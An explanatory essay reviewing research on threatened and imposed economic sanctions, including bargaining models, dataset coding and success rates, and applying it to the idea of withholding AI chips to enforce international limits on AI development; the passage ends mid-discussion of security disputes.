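# Threatened and Imposed Economic Sanctions: The Research, and What It Implies for Withholding AI Chips

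## Economic sanctions and control over AI chips: the basic terms

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or aid that one or more countries impose on another to get it to change a policy. They range from tariffs and export bans to frozen bank accounts and blockades. Until the 1990s most research on them consisted of single-case studies, usually of famous cases, many of which were famous because they had dragged on for years without result. Researchers usually concluded that sanctions do not work. Since then political scientists have built datasets covering hundreds of disputes and found more mixed results. Sanctions sometimes change what a government does, and sometimes the threat alone is enough.

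Training and running large AI models takes great numbers of specialised processors, or AI chips, and a handful of firms in a few countries control their supply. Some researchers propose that states agree to limit how AI is developed or how much computing power goes into it. If a state broke such an agreement, the threat of losing its chip supply might bring it back into compliance. No government has faced such a threat yet, so the evidence on whether it would work has to come from research on sanctions in other disputes, and the findings depend heavily on how researchers define and count those disputes.

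### A dispute over loan guarantees

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe a dataset of 1,412 cases known as TIES. They count an action as a sanction only if a state limits its economic relations with another state in order to change that state's policies. A tariff that merely shelters a domestic industry does not qualify. The state or coalition that threatens or imposes the sanction is the sender, and the state whose behaviour it wants to change is the target. (In the chip trade the target is sometimes a firm.)

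*Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) opens with an example from 1991. The United States and the Soviet Union were sponsoring a peace conference in Madrid between Israel and its Arab neighbours, but Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused to suspend Israel's settlement building in the occupied territories. The administration of President George H. W. Bush then threatened to withhold a 10 billion dollar housing loan unless construction stopped. According to the paper, Israel eventually gave in.

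The United States was the sender and Israel the target. An episode is the whole dispute, from the first threat to the end, and is the unit that sanctions datasets count. A sanction is imposed when it takes legal effect, and the threat stage is the part of an episode before any sanction does. Acquiescence means that the target does all or part of what the sender demanded. According to Walentek and colleagues' account, the 1991 episode ended in acquiescence at the threat stage.

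The historical record is more complicated. Israel had asked the United States to guarantee loans, meaning to repay the lenders if Israel did not, and the money was to help settle immigrants from the Soviet Union. In *The President's News Conference* of 12 September, Bush (1991) said that he had asked Congress to delay the question for 120 days and would use his veto if necessary. He did not publicly demand a halt to settlements that day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, wanted to keep the threat implicit until the Madrid peace conference was under way. According to the Center for Israel Education, Baker made it explicit only on 24 February 1992, almost four months after the delegations had met in Madrid.

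Shamir refused the demand on settlements, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian in *The Madrid Conference, 1991*, though the pressure "undoubtedly played a role" in his decision to attend the conference. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, who took office in the summer of 1992, made a partial concession by cutting government spending on some settlements. Baker showed no sign of asking Rabin for the total freeze he had asked of Shamir, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Israelis Confident as Baker Eases Conditions for Aid*. In August 1992, Bush announced that the two governments had agreed on the principles for up to 10 billion dollars in guarantees, according to *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin of Israel* (1992).

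Whether the threat succeeded depends on what the demand was. If it was that Israel attend the Madrid conference, Israel agreed within weeks. If it was a settlement freeze, one prime minister refused and the next partly complied, most of a year later. Walentek and colleagues cite earlier work by the political scientist Daniel Drezner for their version, but his *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024) gives the demand as attendance at Madrid and puts the guarantees at about 3 billion dollars. A coder could also defend classifying the episode as either a threat or an imposed sanction, because Washington cut nothing that Israel already had but for about eleven months held back money that Israel wanted, and TIES counts a cut in aid as a sanction.

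Every dataset needs rules for separating episodes and classifying their outcomes. In TIES, each episode has a single target, so when the United States and Canada sanctioned both India and Pakistan over nuclear proliferation, the coders recorded two cases. An episode ends when the target satisfies the sender, when the sender lifts the sanction, or when the sender clearly drops the threat. If the sender stops mentioning the threat without clearly dropping it, the coders close the case a year after the last news of it, and any later threat opens a new case. If a government repeats an ignored threat every couple of years, the coders will therefore record several failures, though a historian might see one long dispute. The coders also record whether the target acquiesced partly or fully, the two sides negotiated a settlement, the sender gave up, or the dispute ended in stalemate, and whether this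 happened before or after sanctions were imposed.

### Credibility, costs and standing threats

A threat can only work if the target thinks the sender may carry it out. Credibility is how likely the target thinks that is. In September 1991 Israel had some reason to doubt Bush's veto threat, since the guarantees had strong support in Congress, including among his own Republicans, and Bush complained one day that about a thousand lobbyists were working against him. But he had made the threat in public. Voters or colleagues may punish a leader who backs down from a public threat, and researchers call this punishment the audience cost. The prospect of it helps the sender during the dispute, because a leader who would suffer from retreating is more likely to carry out the threat.

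The sender cost works against the audience cost. It is the harm a sanction does to the side that imposes it, including harm from retaliation. Refusing a guarantee costs the guarantor no money, so the sender cost in 1991 was almost entirely political. Withholding chips does cost money, because the seller gives up revenue. The target cost is the harm to the other side. It tends to shrink over time through adaptation, as the target and its firms find new suppliers, substitutes and ways to smuggle, or draw on stockpiles.

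Drezner points out that the sender has to convince the target both that it will impose the sanction if the target refuses and that it will lift the sanction if the target complies. The second promise is easy to forget. When a reporter asked Bush in 1991 whether he had promised to support the guarantees if Israel and its supporters in Congress accepted the delay, he answered "Absolutely not" and said only that the principle of aid to immigrants would still be valid after the 120 days. He later recommended the guarantees to Congress, after Israel's policy changed.

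The 1991 threat was aimed at one country over one dispute, whereas a standing threat is a rule, announced in advance, that a named act will bring sanctions, whoever commits it. US laws that prescribe sanctions for states that spread nuclear weapons or sponsor terrorism are standing threats, and a chip cutoff written into an AI agreement would be one too. Morgan and colleagues remark that, in one sense, the United States is threatening every state all the time. Counting every compliant country as a success would vastly overstate how well threats work, so they record a case only when a country is already in violation when the law passes or violates it later.

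The rule is sensible, but it affects how the data can be applied to an AI agreement, because the dataset leaves out any government that considered breaking such a law and decided against it. Where the violation came after the law, the standing threat had already failed once, and the data can only show whether the violator then reversed course. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the actors' own choices determined which cases we observe. Studies of imposed sanctions alone have another selection effect, since they leave out every target that gave in to the threat.

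### Coercion and denial

The sanctions discussed so far are meant to change the target's mind, which is coercion. A government may also cut off trade to keep a capability out of the target's hands whatever the target decides, which is denial. Drezner gives two examples of sanctions with "no real demand made." One is the embargo on technology exports to the Soviet Union that the NATO allies ran during the Cold War through a committee called CoCom. The other is the recent US-led controls on semiconductor exports to China, which Japan and the Netherlands have joined.

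A cutoff imposed without a demand cannot be scored as a success or failure of coercion, because coders score an episode by comparing what the target did with what the sender asked for. For example, they could not have counted a change in Soviet policy during the CoCom years as acquiescence, or the lack of one as defiance. Denial should be judged by how much less of the capability the target has than it would have had without the cutoff. This is a matter of degree, and engineers and economists are better placed to estimate it than coders of diplomatic disputes.

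Published counts do not always separate coercion from denial. Drezner says that most datasets count either a change in behaviour or successful containment of the target's capabilities as a success, so the usual success rates, roughly one in four to two in five, probably include some denial as well as coercion. TIES covers cases where the sender meant to change the target's policy, yet its coding manual has a category for disputes over denying strategic materials. The distinction is also unclear when a sender makes demands so large that nobody expects the target to meet them. Drezner's example is the list that the Trump administration presented to Iran after leaving the nuclear deal in 2018. The stated demands made it a case of coercion, but in his view the aims included bringing down the regime and weakening the economy until Iran could do less abroad.

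For AI chips, the two aims overlap in an unusual way. If the breach is training models with more computing power than an agreement allows, withholding chips both punishes the breach and removes some of the means of continuing it. Even if the threat failed to coerce the target, carrying it out could still do some good as denial. The aims can also conflict, because coercion requires the sender to restore supply once the target complies, and a target that suspects the sender wants to keep it behind permanently has little reason to comply.

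### Who can cut off AI chips

An AI chip goes through several stages before it reaches a data centre, and a few firms hold nearly the whole market at most of them. The first stage is design. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. All three companies are American, as is the smaller designer AMD. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the other designers whose sales it tracks are Huawei and Cambricon, both Chinese.

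The American designers have most of their chips made by contract manufacturers, or foundries, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC took 72.5 per cent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4 per cent for SMIC of China, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These figures cover both old and new manufacturing processes, so they are only a rough guide to the leading edge, the processes with the smallest features, on which the best AI chips depend. TSMC dominates there too, but TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had chips from their newest, 2-nanometre processes on the market in the first quarter of the year, before TSMC did. SMIC's revenue share is close to Samsung's, but this does not show that the two are equal in AI processors,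 since TrendForce attributes SMIC's growth to orders for PCs, networking products and the lesser chips that surround an AI processor.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three companies in this market for the second quarter of 2026: SK Hynix with 50 per cent and Samsung with 33, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron with 18. No Chinese company is listed, but in ordinary memory China's CXMT went from 4 to 10 per cent of the market in a year, so such shares can change quickly.

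Chipmakers use extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells these machines, according to Tom's Hardware.

What the target loses, and how soon, depends on where the sender cuts the supply chain. If the sender stops finished chips, the target's data centres stop growing almost at once, unless the target has stockpiles or other sellers. Cutting off foundry services or memory also hurts a target that designs its own chips. Refusing lithography machines does little in the first year but hampers any later attempt to build a domestic industry. None of these measures disables the chips a target already has, but those chips become a smaller share of the world total as it grows. Epoch AI estimates that available AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held, a country whose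 stock was frozen today would have about 30 per cent of its present share of world capacity after one year and about 9 per cent of it after two.

### The legal instruments

The United States can restrict chip supplies through its Commerce Department's export rules. The basic instrument is the export licence, which permits a seller to ship a controlled item to a particular buyer or country. The department can grant a licence, grant it with conditions, or refuse it.

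The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that the US Commerce Department regards as a risk to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them the items each listing covers, and the department's stated policy for many of those listed is to presume that it will refuse a licence.

A denial order is harsher because it bars a named party from receiving any item subject to US export rules. The US imposed one on the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE in 2018.

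The foreign direct product rule extends US control to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Chip factories nearly everywhere use American tools, so the US government can require a licence for a chip that a Taiwanese plant makes and ships directly to a third country. The other supplier governments have their own export laws. For example, ASML needs a Dutch licence to send its most advanced machines outside the European Union.

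Any of these instruments can serve coercion or denial. A refused licence looks the same in both cases, and the government does not have to state in the refusal what the buyer's country would have to do for the licence to be approved. A sender that means to coerce has to state that demand separately.

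## What bargaining models predict about threats

A government that would rather give in than suffer sanctions has a reason to give in before they start, as Drezner points out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). If most targets reason this way, threats should produce most of the successes, and imposed sanctions should mostly fail. Several researchers have checked this argument using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The argument holds under certain conditions, including that the sanction does fairly little harm to the sender, which may not be true of withholding AI chips.

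### The basic game

Most of the models share a sequence of moves that Drezner sets out. The sender threatens to cut off some trade or aid unless the target meets a specific demand. The target yields or holds out. If it holds out, the sender either backs down or imposes the sanction. Some models add a last move, in which the sanctioned target complies or stands firm. Nearly all of them treat each government as a single actor that knows what it wants, though Bapat and Kwon's 2015 model also includes firms as players.

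One solves such a game by working backwards from the end. Suppose each side knows everything about the other. If the sender would rather back down than impose the sanction, the target knows this and holds out, so the sender has no reason to make the threat. If the sender would impose it, the target compares what it would lose from the sanction with what it would lose by conceding. If it would lose 3 from the sanction and 4 by meeting the full demand, it refuses the full demand. But if the demand can be divided, the sender can ask for slightly less than three quarters of it. The target then agrees, because it loses slightly less than 3 by doing so, and the sender gets most of what it wanted without imposing a sanction.

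So either the sender makes no threat, or it makes one and the target yields. In both cases, the sender never imposes a sanction.

Governments often impose sanctions, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) had already examined the same puzzle for war. Fighting harms both sides, so two rational governments should prefer to agree beforehand on whatever terms the fighting would have produced. Fearon found three reasons they might fail to do so, and sanctions theorists have adopted all three.

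One obstacle to a settlement is private information: a government knows how much pain it will put up with, but its opponent doesn't. The government can't credibly tell its opponent, because a target that would give in within a week has reason to talk like one that never will, and the sender can't tell the two apart by what they say.

Another is the inability to commit. Both sides may prefer a deal to a fight, but one would gain by breaking it later. A target may fear, for example, that a concession will strengthen the sender, which will then demand more.

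The last reason is that the stakes may be indivisible. Fearon's example is which prince sits on the throne of Spain. He finds this reason the least convincing, because governments can usually add a payment, bring in another issue, take turns or even draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two governments could draw lots for the Spanish throne, for example, if each trusted the other to accept the result after losing. In any case, a limit on computing power is easy to divide, because it is a number that can be set higher or lower.

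### Three explanations for imposed sanctions

Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) relies on commitment problems and indivisibility. Both sides have full information, but they also think about their next dispute. A concession now may weaken the target's position later and give it a reputation for yielding. A sender that expects many future conflicts with the target is therefore quick to threaten, even at some cost to itself, and a target that expects them concedes little. Against an ally, the sender threatens only if the sanction would cost it very little and hurt the target a lot, but it gets substantial concessions when it does threaten. The article version of the model, *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), concludes that senders get the most when they care least about their reputation or about who gains more.

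In this model, sanctions take effect only if the demand is indivisible and both sides expect a good deal of future conflict, and the result is then a long deadlock. The target refuses even though it fully believes the threat. If the state that broke an AI agreement were a rival of the chip suppliers, making the threat more credible would not solve this problem.

Smith (1995), in *The success and use of economic sanctions*, starts from private information instead. The sender does not know whether the target would rather resist or yield. Smith's game runs in continuous time, so it also covers how long sanctions last. According to Drezner's summary, Smith expects sanctions to be short, and expects some never to begin because the target changes its policy first, especially if backing down under sanctions would be damaging for it.

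In a model Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou published in 2004, neither the sender nor the target knows how resolute the other is, and the issue is indivisible. Drezner reports that they too conclude that studying only imposed sanctions will systematically miss successes. He finds it striking that models with such different assumptions about who knows what agree on this.

### The Morgan and Miers model

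T. Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers presented their model at a conference in 1999 and never published it, but it is among the most cited in the field. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) sets it out in full. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution shows how the success of threats and the success of imposed sanctions depend on each other.

The game begins just after the threat. The sender values winning the dispute at S. A sanction that lasted indefinitely would cost the sender Cs, but only a fraction b of that if the target complied soon after the sanction began. A weak target values keeping its policy at V. A lasting sanction would cost it Ct, but only a fraction a of that if it complied quickly. Each side's payoff is zero if it gives way without any sanction.

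| How the episode ends | Sender's payoff | Weak target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Target yields to the threat | S | 0 |
| Target holds out, sender backs down | 0 | V |
| Sender imposes, target complies | S − bCs | −aCt |
| Sender imposes, target stands firm | −Cs | V − Ct |

A target is weak if it would comply once the sanction started, which requires −aCt > V − Ct. A tough target cares so much about the issue, or would suffer so little, that it prefers even a lasting sanction to giving way, so it always holds out and always stands firm. A share p of targets is weak and the rest are tough. Both sides know p, but the sender can't tell which kind it is facing.

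This example uses p = 0.6, S = 10, b = 0.25, V = 4, Ct = 10 and a = 0.3. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern they produce matters. A weak target under sanctions gets −3 if it complies and −6 if it stands firm, so it complies. The sender's cost, Cs, starts at 2.

Neither always yielding to the threat nor always holding out is a stable strategy for weak targets. If weak targets always yielded, any target that held out would have to be tough. The sender would then back down, since sanctioning a tough target is a pure loss, so weak targets would do better to hold out. If weak targets always held out, six in ten of the defiant targets would be weak. Sanctions would then be well worth imposing, so weak targets would do better to yield.

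Only a mixture can last, in which weak targets sometimes hold out and the sender sometimes imposes sanctions. The probabilities can represent each side's uncertainty about what the other will do, rather than governments choosing at random. A player is willing to mix two options only if it values both equally, and all three results follow from this indifference condition.

Start with the sender, facing a target that has held out. Let p′ be the probability that this target is weak. Backing down is worth 0. Imposing is worth p′(S − bCs) − (1 − p′)Cs. The two are equal when

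p′ = Cs / [S + (1 − b)Cs].

Weak targets comply once sanctioned and tough ones never do, so p′ is also the success rate of imposed sanctions. When Cs is 2, that rate is 2/11.5, or about 17 per cent.

Next comes r, the probability that a weak target holds out. Out of all targets, a share pr is weak and holds out, and a share 1 − p is tough and holds out. The sender is indifferent when its possible gains from the weak ones balance its possible losses on the tough ones, that is, when pr(S − bCs) = (1 − p)Cs. Therefore

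r = (1 − p)Cs / [p(S − bCs)].

Here r is about 0.14. The share of threats that succeed at once is p(1 − r), or about 52 per cent.

Finally, q is the probability that the sender imposes after a refusal. A weak target gets 0 by yielding. By holding out it gets V if the sender backs down and −aCt if the sender imposes, so it is indifferent when (1 − q)V = qaCt. This gives

q = V / (V + aCt),

which is 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

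### When the sanction costs the sender more

Now raise the sender cost from 2 to 6 and leave everything else alone. Out of 1,000 threats, the model gives these results.

| | Cs = 2 | Cs = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Target yields to the threat | 516 | 318 |
| Target holds out, sender backs down | 207 | 292 |
| Sender imposes, target complies | 48 | 161 |
| Sender imposes, target stands firm | 229 | 229 |
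| Share of all threats that succeed at once | 52% | 32% |
| Share of imposed sanctions that succeed | 17% | 41% |

Imposed sanctions now succeed more often than threats. A sender that would lose a lot by sanctioning a tough target will impose only if a good many of the defiant targets are weak. Weak targets can therefore bluff more often, and 47 per cent of them now hold out instead of 14. More of the targets that are sanctioned are then bluffing, so the success rate of imposed sanctions goes up. But the sender's total successes, before and after imposition, fall from 564 to 479. With the other numbers as they are, the two success rates are equal when the sender cost is about 5, half of what the issue is worth to the sender.

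The claim that threats work better than imposed sanctions is therefore less robust than Drezner's survey of the models suggests. It holds whether the uncertainty is on one side or both, but in this model it fails if the sanction costs the sender enough. It also depends on how episodes are counted, so two researchers could look at the same episodes and disagree about which stage works better. If the threat total includes only episodes that ended before any sanction began, the success rate at the threat stage is 71 per cent when the sender cost is 2 and 52 per cent when it is 6. Threats then stay ahead of imposed sanctions until the sender cost reaches about 7.

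Some of the model's other results are hard to believe. The sender's cost does not appear in the formula for q, so a sender that faces a refusal is just as likely to impose an expensive sanction as a cheap one. Because more targets refuse when the sanction is expensive, the sender imposes the expensive one more often, 390 times against 277. Oddly, if the target's cost, Ct, doubles to 20, the sender imposes after only 40 per cent of refusals. The chance of a sanction falls because a smaller risk of a worse penalty is enough to keep a weak target undecided. Morgan and Kobayashi explain the fall differently, saying that a sender will take defiance of a very painful threat as a sign that the target is tough, but in the algebra the sender's belief p′ doesn't depend on Ct. When they tested predictions of this kind on the TIES data, they found almost no support for them.

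### Selection as a prediction

In the mixed equilibrium, the sender is indifferent between imposing sanctions and backing down, so imposing them is worth nothing to it on average. Its gains come entirely from targets that yield to the threat, and are about 5.2 per threat when the sender cost is 2 and 3.2 when it is 6. But if the sender stopped imposing sanctions, weak targets would notice and stop yielding, so a government may be right to impose sanctions that will probably fail.

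Someone who looked only at imposed sanctions could badly misjudge such a policy. Suppose the sender finds a more painful sanction that turns some tough targets into weak ones, raising p from 0.6 to 0.8. With the sender cost at 2, the share of threats that succeed at once rises from 52 to 76 per cent, but the success rate of imposed sanctions stays at 17 per cent because p does not appear in its formula. Game Theory 101's *Selection Problems*, a teaching page, makes the general point that nobody observes the most effective sanctions.

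Selection may also work in the other direction. Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz (2005), in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?*, note that a sender that cares about results will reconsider its chances of success after a threat fails, and will impose sanctions only if those chances still look good enough. The sanctions that are imposed should then have better prospects than sanctions would have after failed threats in general. The sender in Morgan and Miers's model can't select cases this way, because all it learns about a defiant target is that the target defied the threat. A real government may well learn more from its diplomats and intelligence services.

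None of this proves that unseen successes exist. Other scholars hold that governments impose sanctions to satisfy voters or lobbies at home, or to punish, without expecting the target to change its policy. These theories also predict that imposed sanctions will mostly fail, but they differ from the bargaining models on threats. Drezner points out that a sanction meant for an audience at home is of no use until the government imposes it, whereas if the bargaining models are right, many threats must have worked without any sanction. Deciding between the theories therefore requires evidence that includes threats that ended before a sanction took effect.

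### When a target yields late

Hovi and colleagues ask why a target would refuse a threat and then yield to the sanction. If the target knew from the start how much the sanction would hurt, whether it would be imposed, and whether complying would end it, it learns nothing new when the sanction begins and should keep refusing. They conclude that an imposed sanction works only if the target misjudged at least one of these things and then discovered its mistake.

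A target that resists a threat but gives in after sanctions are imposed may have thought the threat was empty. After Soviet police arrested six British citizens on charges that included sabotage and espionage, Britain threatened to act against Soviet imports unless Moscow called off the trial. The trial went ahead, and two of the men went to prison in April 1933. Britain imposed an embargo a week later. By June the two governments were talking, and Moscow released the prisoners shortly afterwards.

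The target may also have underestimated the harm. Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence in 1965 and expected the resulting sanctions to fade. They lasted, strengthened the opposition, and made the guerrilla war harder for the government to fight. It accepted a settlement in 1979. Scholars disagree about how much of this the sanctions caused.

The target may also have thought that complying would not help. Libya refused to hand over two suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing partly because it expected the United States to block any lifting of the UN sanctions. It handed them over for trial in the Netherlands after the Security Council resolved to suspend the sanctions once they arrived. Hovi and colleagues offer the three cases as illustrations and do not claim that they prove the theory.

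Their list leaves out the weak target in Morgan and Miers's model, who refuses without making a mistake. This target knows that the sender imposes sanctions after 57 per cent of refusals, takes the risk, and is sanctioned. It learns nothing from the sanction about how much sanctions hurt. So a target that yields late may have misjudged the sender or may just have been unlucky, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell which.

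Hovi and colleagues also build a formal model that resembles the standing threat an AI agreement would contain. The target first decides whether to break the rule. The sender can then do nothing, impose mild sanctions that the target will sit out, or impose potent ones that will make it yield. Mild sanctions have some appeal because they reduce the criticism a government would face at home for doing nothing. The sender chooses potent sanctions only if the harm from the violation, together with the criticism at home for a weaker response, outweighs what potent sanctions would cost the sender until the target gave in.

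The target does not know which kind of sender it faces. It breaks the rule if the gain it expects from facing a timid or half-hearted sender outweighs the harm it expects from a brief period of sanctions by a determined one. If the sender turns out to be determined, the target suffers the potent sanctions and returns to compliance. A standing threat that fails to deter a violation could therefore still restore compliance, provided the sanctions are harsher than the violator expected.

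### Costs that fall only once

All of these late successes assume that a target can reduce its losses by complying. Morgan and Miers also considered a target that would yield to avoid any sanction but would stand firm once the sanction had begun. This happens when a is close to 1, so that a short sanction costs the target nearly as much as a permanent one. They left this type out because, they argued, a sender has no reason to design a sanction it can't usefully lift.

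Morgan and Kobayashi now think it may be common for a sanction to do most of its harm to the target at the start. A firm that loses its supplier pays to find another, redesign its product or close down. Lifting the sanction doesn't return that money, and going back to the old supplier may be just as expensive. A target whose losses are mostly one-time costs like these has a strong reason to yield before the sanction starts and almost none afterwards. Morgan and Kobayashi add that such a target might still resist a threat, hoping that the sender's officials will enforce the sanction poorly.

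Against this type of target, imposing the sanction costs the sender Cs and achieves nothing, while backing down costs nothing. A target that understood this would ignore the threat, even though it fears the sanction. The threat is credible only if the sender would lose something by backing down.

### Audience costs

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. Leaders who back down face a domestic political penalty, called audience costs, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. In the model, the side that can generate larger audience costs is always less likely to back down. Once the crisis is under way, the publicly known balance of military power has no direct effect on which side backs down. Fearon expected democracies to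 have the advantage because their leaders face stronger domestic audiences.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares two ways of making a threat believable. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that will hurt them badly if they break it, or they can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops. In the model, leaders never bluff with either signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

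Morgan and Miers's game has no audience costs, but they can be added by having the sender lose A whenever it backs down. This changes the condition for the sender's indifference, and the success rate of imposed sanctions becomes (Cs − A) / [S + (1 − b)Cs]. For the expensive sanction in the example, with a sender cost of 6, setting A at 3 raises the share of threats that succeed at once from 32 to 50 per cent and lowers the success rate of imposed sanctions from 41 to 21 per cent. If A is greater than the sender cost, the sender always carries out its threat. Every weak target then yields at once and only tough ones face sanctions, so every imposed sanction fails.

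So a sender could make up for an expensive sanction by committing itself in public, if audience costs are real and large enough. Researchers still argue about that. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes two "fervid debates", one over whether audience costs exist and the other over how anyone would know. Selection is again part of the difficulty, because leaders who expect heavy penalties for backing down will avoid doing so, and researchers will rarely observe the heaviest penalties.

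## How often threats and imposed sanctions succeed

Bargaining models predict that threats will usually work better than imposed sanctions, provided that the sanction does not cost the sender too much. Researchers have tested this by collecting episodes, judging which ones the sender won, and comparing success rates. Published rates for imposed sanctions range from about 5 per cent to over 40 per cent. In one large sample, whether threats succeed more often than imposed sanctions depends on which threats one counts.

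### Counting imposed sanctions

Early statistical research relied heavily on one collection of cases, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. Its third edition (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases between 1914 and 2000, which produce 204 observations because some cases have several targets or phases. Hufbauer and colleagues judge 70 of these observations, or 34 per cent, to be successes.

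They score each observation twice on a scale from 1 to 4, once for how far the sender got what it wanted and once for how much the sanctions contributed to that. They multiply the two scores and count a product of 9 or more as a success. If the sender partly achieved its goal and sanctions made a modest contribution, the observation scores 3 × 3 = 9 and is a success. If the sender got everything it wanted but sanctions played only a minor part, it scores 4 × 2 = 8 and is a failure.

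The success rate depends heavily on what the sender demands. Senders that wanted a modest change, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded in 22 of 43 observations, or 51 per cent. The rate for all more ambitious demands, including regime change and weakening a rival's armed forces, was 30 per cent.

The 1990 edition also gave 34 per cent overall, but only 24 per cent for sanctions imposed after 1973, as Drezner reports. Readers took this as a sign that sanctions were losing their force. The 2007 edition shows a much smaller decline, from 34 per cent in 1945–1969 to 31 per cent in 1970–1989, and then a rise to 36 per cent in the 1990s. The American success rate fell more sharply over the same periods, from 50 per cent to 24, before recovering to 34. When the United States acted without much help from others, it succeeded in 10 of 16 cases in the first period, 8 of 41 in the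 second and 2 of 11 in the third. Hufbauer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the relative decline of the American economy, which after the Second World War was sometimes the only supplier of critical goods. Advanced AI chips are one of the few products for which the United States and its allies are still in something like that position.

Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) accepts five of the 40 successes that the 1990 edition claimed among 115 cases. He argues that direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute in 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and he judged three indeterminate. Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of about 4 per cent, which other writers usually round up to 5.

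Pape defines economic sanctions narrowly, as attempts to change a government's political behaviour by making its country poorer. He counts a US threat against China over human rights as a sanction, but treats one over copyright as part of a trade war, which he excludes. He also excludes economic warfare, which aims to weaken a rival's military production. A chip cutoff meant purely as denial would be what he calls a strategic embargo, a special case of economic warfare.

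The larger disagreement is about cases in which military force was also used. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions contributed to the outcome, while Pape asks whether they achieved it on their own. Hufbauer and colleagues' 2007 list of successes includes the blockade of Germany in the First World War, with a score of 12. The blockade plainly harmed Germany, but hardly anyone would say it won the war by itself. Hufbauer and colleagues concede that governments should not count on sanctions alone to achieve their declared aims, so the two sides are closer on this point than their success rates of 34 and 5 per cent suggest.

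Force explains only part of the gap. Counting as successes all 18 cases that Pape attributes to force would raise his rate only to 20 per cent. The rest of the difference comes from disputes over what the target conceded and what counts as a sanction, which can be settled only case by case. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that optimists and sceptics both cited the 34 per cent figure in support of their views. Optimists found it higher than they had been told to expect, and sceptics doubted that it was valid or, if valid, impressive.

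### Adding the threats

None of this tests the bargaining models, because the collection contained hardly any threats that ended without sanctions. Drezner counted 116 cases in the 1990 edition and found only five such threats, four of which succeeded completely. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote that edition, told him that there were "many that we have missed."

The 2007 edition has 11 such cases, and nine were successes. In 1925, for example, the League of Nations warned Greece of a possible blockade and economic sanctions unless it stopped border skirmishes with Bulgaria, and Greece gave way. In 1996 Paraguay's neighbours threatened to expel it from their trade bloc, Mercosur, if an army commander overthrew the president, and the coup attempt collapsed. The two failures were a Western threat against East Germany over the Berlin Wall and a Soviet one against Romania. The success rate for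 the rest of the collection is 61 of 193, or 32 per cent.

Hufbauer and colleagues call the nine successes out of 11 easy victories over targets that were probably inclined to change course anyway, so they are weaker support for the models than the count alone would suggest. The sample probably also overrepresents successes, because a threat that the target ignores and the sender forgets may leave less of a record than one that stops a coup.

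Drezner therefore looked for disputes in which the law requires the sender to threaten openly, and found them in American economic policy. Under a provision called Section 301, the United States threatens countries that keep out its exports. It also threatens to withdraw tariff reductions from developing countries that ignore basic labour standards, and to restrict trade with countries that break environmental rules. Most of these procedures include a formal step in which officials announce the threat, so researchers can see the threats that failed as well as those that worked.

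Other scholars had already compiled and coded the 195 cases. For trade and environmental disputes, success required the target to change its law and enforce the change. For labour disputes, both government and non-governmental reports had to record a significant improvement.

| Subject of the dispute | Success where the US only threatened | Success where the US imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
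| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (66.7%) | 25 of 60 (41.7%) |

Threats succeeded more often than imposed sanctions in all three areas. The difference in trade disputes could be due to chance (it narrowly misses even the lenient 10 per cent level of significance), but the other two are significant at the 1 per cent level. Imposed sanctions also succeeded unusually often in the environmental cases. Elizabeth DeSombre, who collected those cases, found that many targets gave in within days of imposition, once they realised that the United States had not been bluffing.

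### From economic disputes to security disputes

All 195 cases are about regulation or market access, and the United States is the sender in every one. Pape accepts that economic pressure is useful in purely economic disputes but thinks this is little evidence of whether it can achieve more ambitious political goals. Drezner anticipated this objection and gave a three-part answer.

In a security dispute, the target may fear an attack as well as a sanction, so a concession may not be due to the sanction. Drezner replies that at least six statistical studies had included military threats or the balance of military power, and none had found that these significantly helped sanctions succeed. This is reasonable evidence, although nearly all of it came from the dataset whose coding Pape disputes.

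Critics also say the stakes are lower in economic disputes. Drezner answers that most of the cases in the 1990 collection involved modest demands too, and that telling a country to rewrite its labour laws is a serious intrusion on its sovereignty. The 2007 edition weakens the first point. Only 43 of its 204 observations involve modest changes, and those succeeded far more often than the rest.

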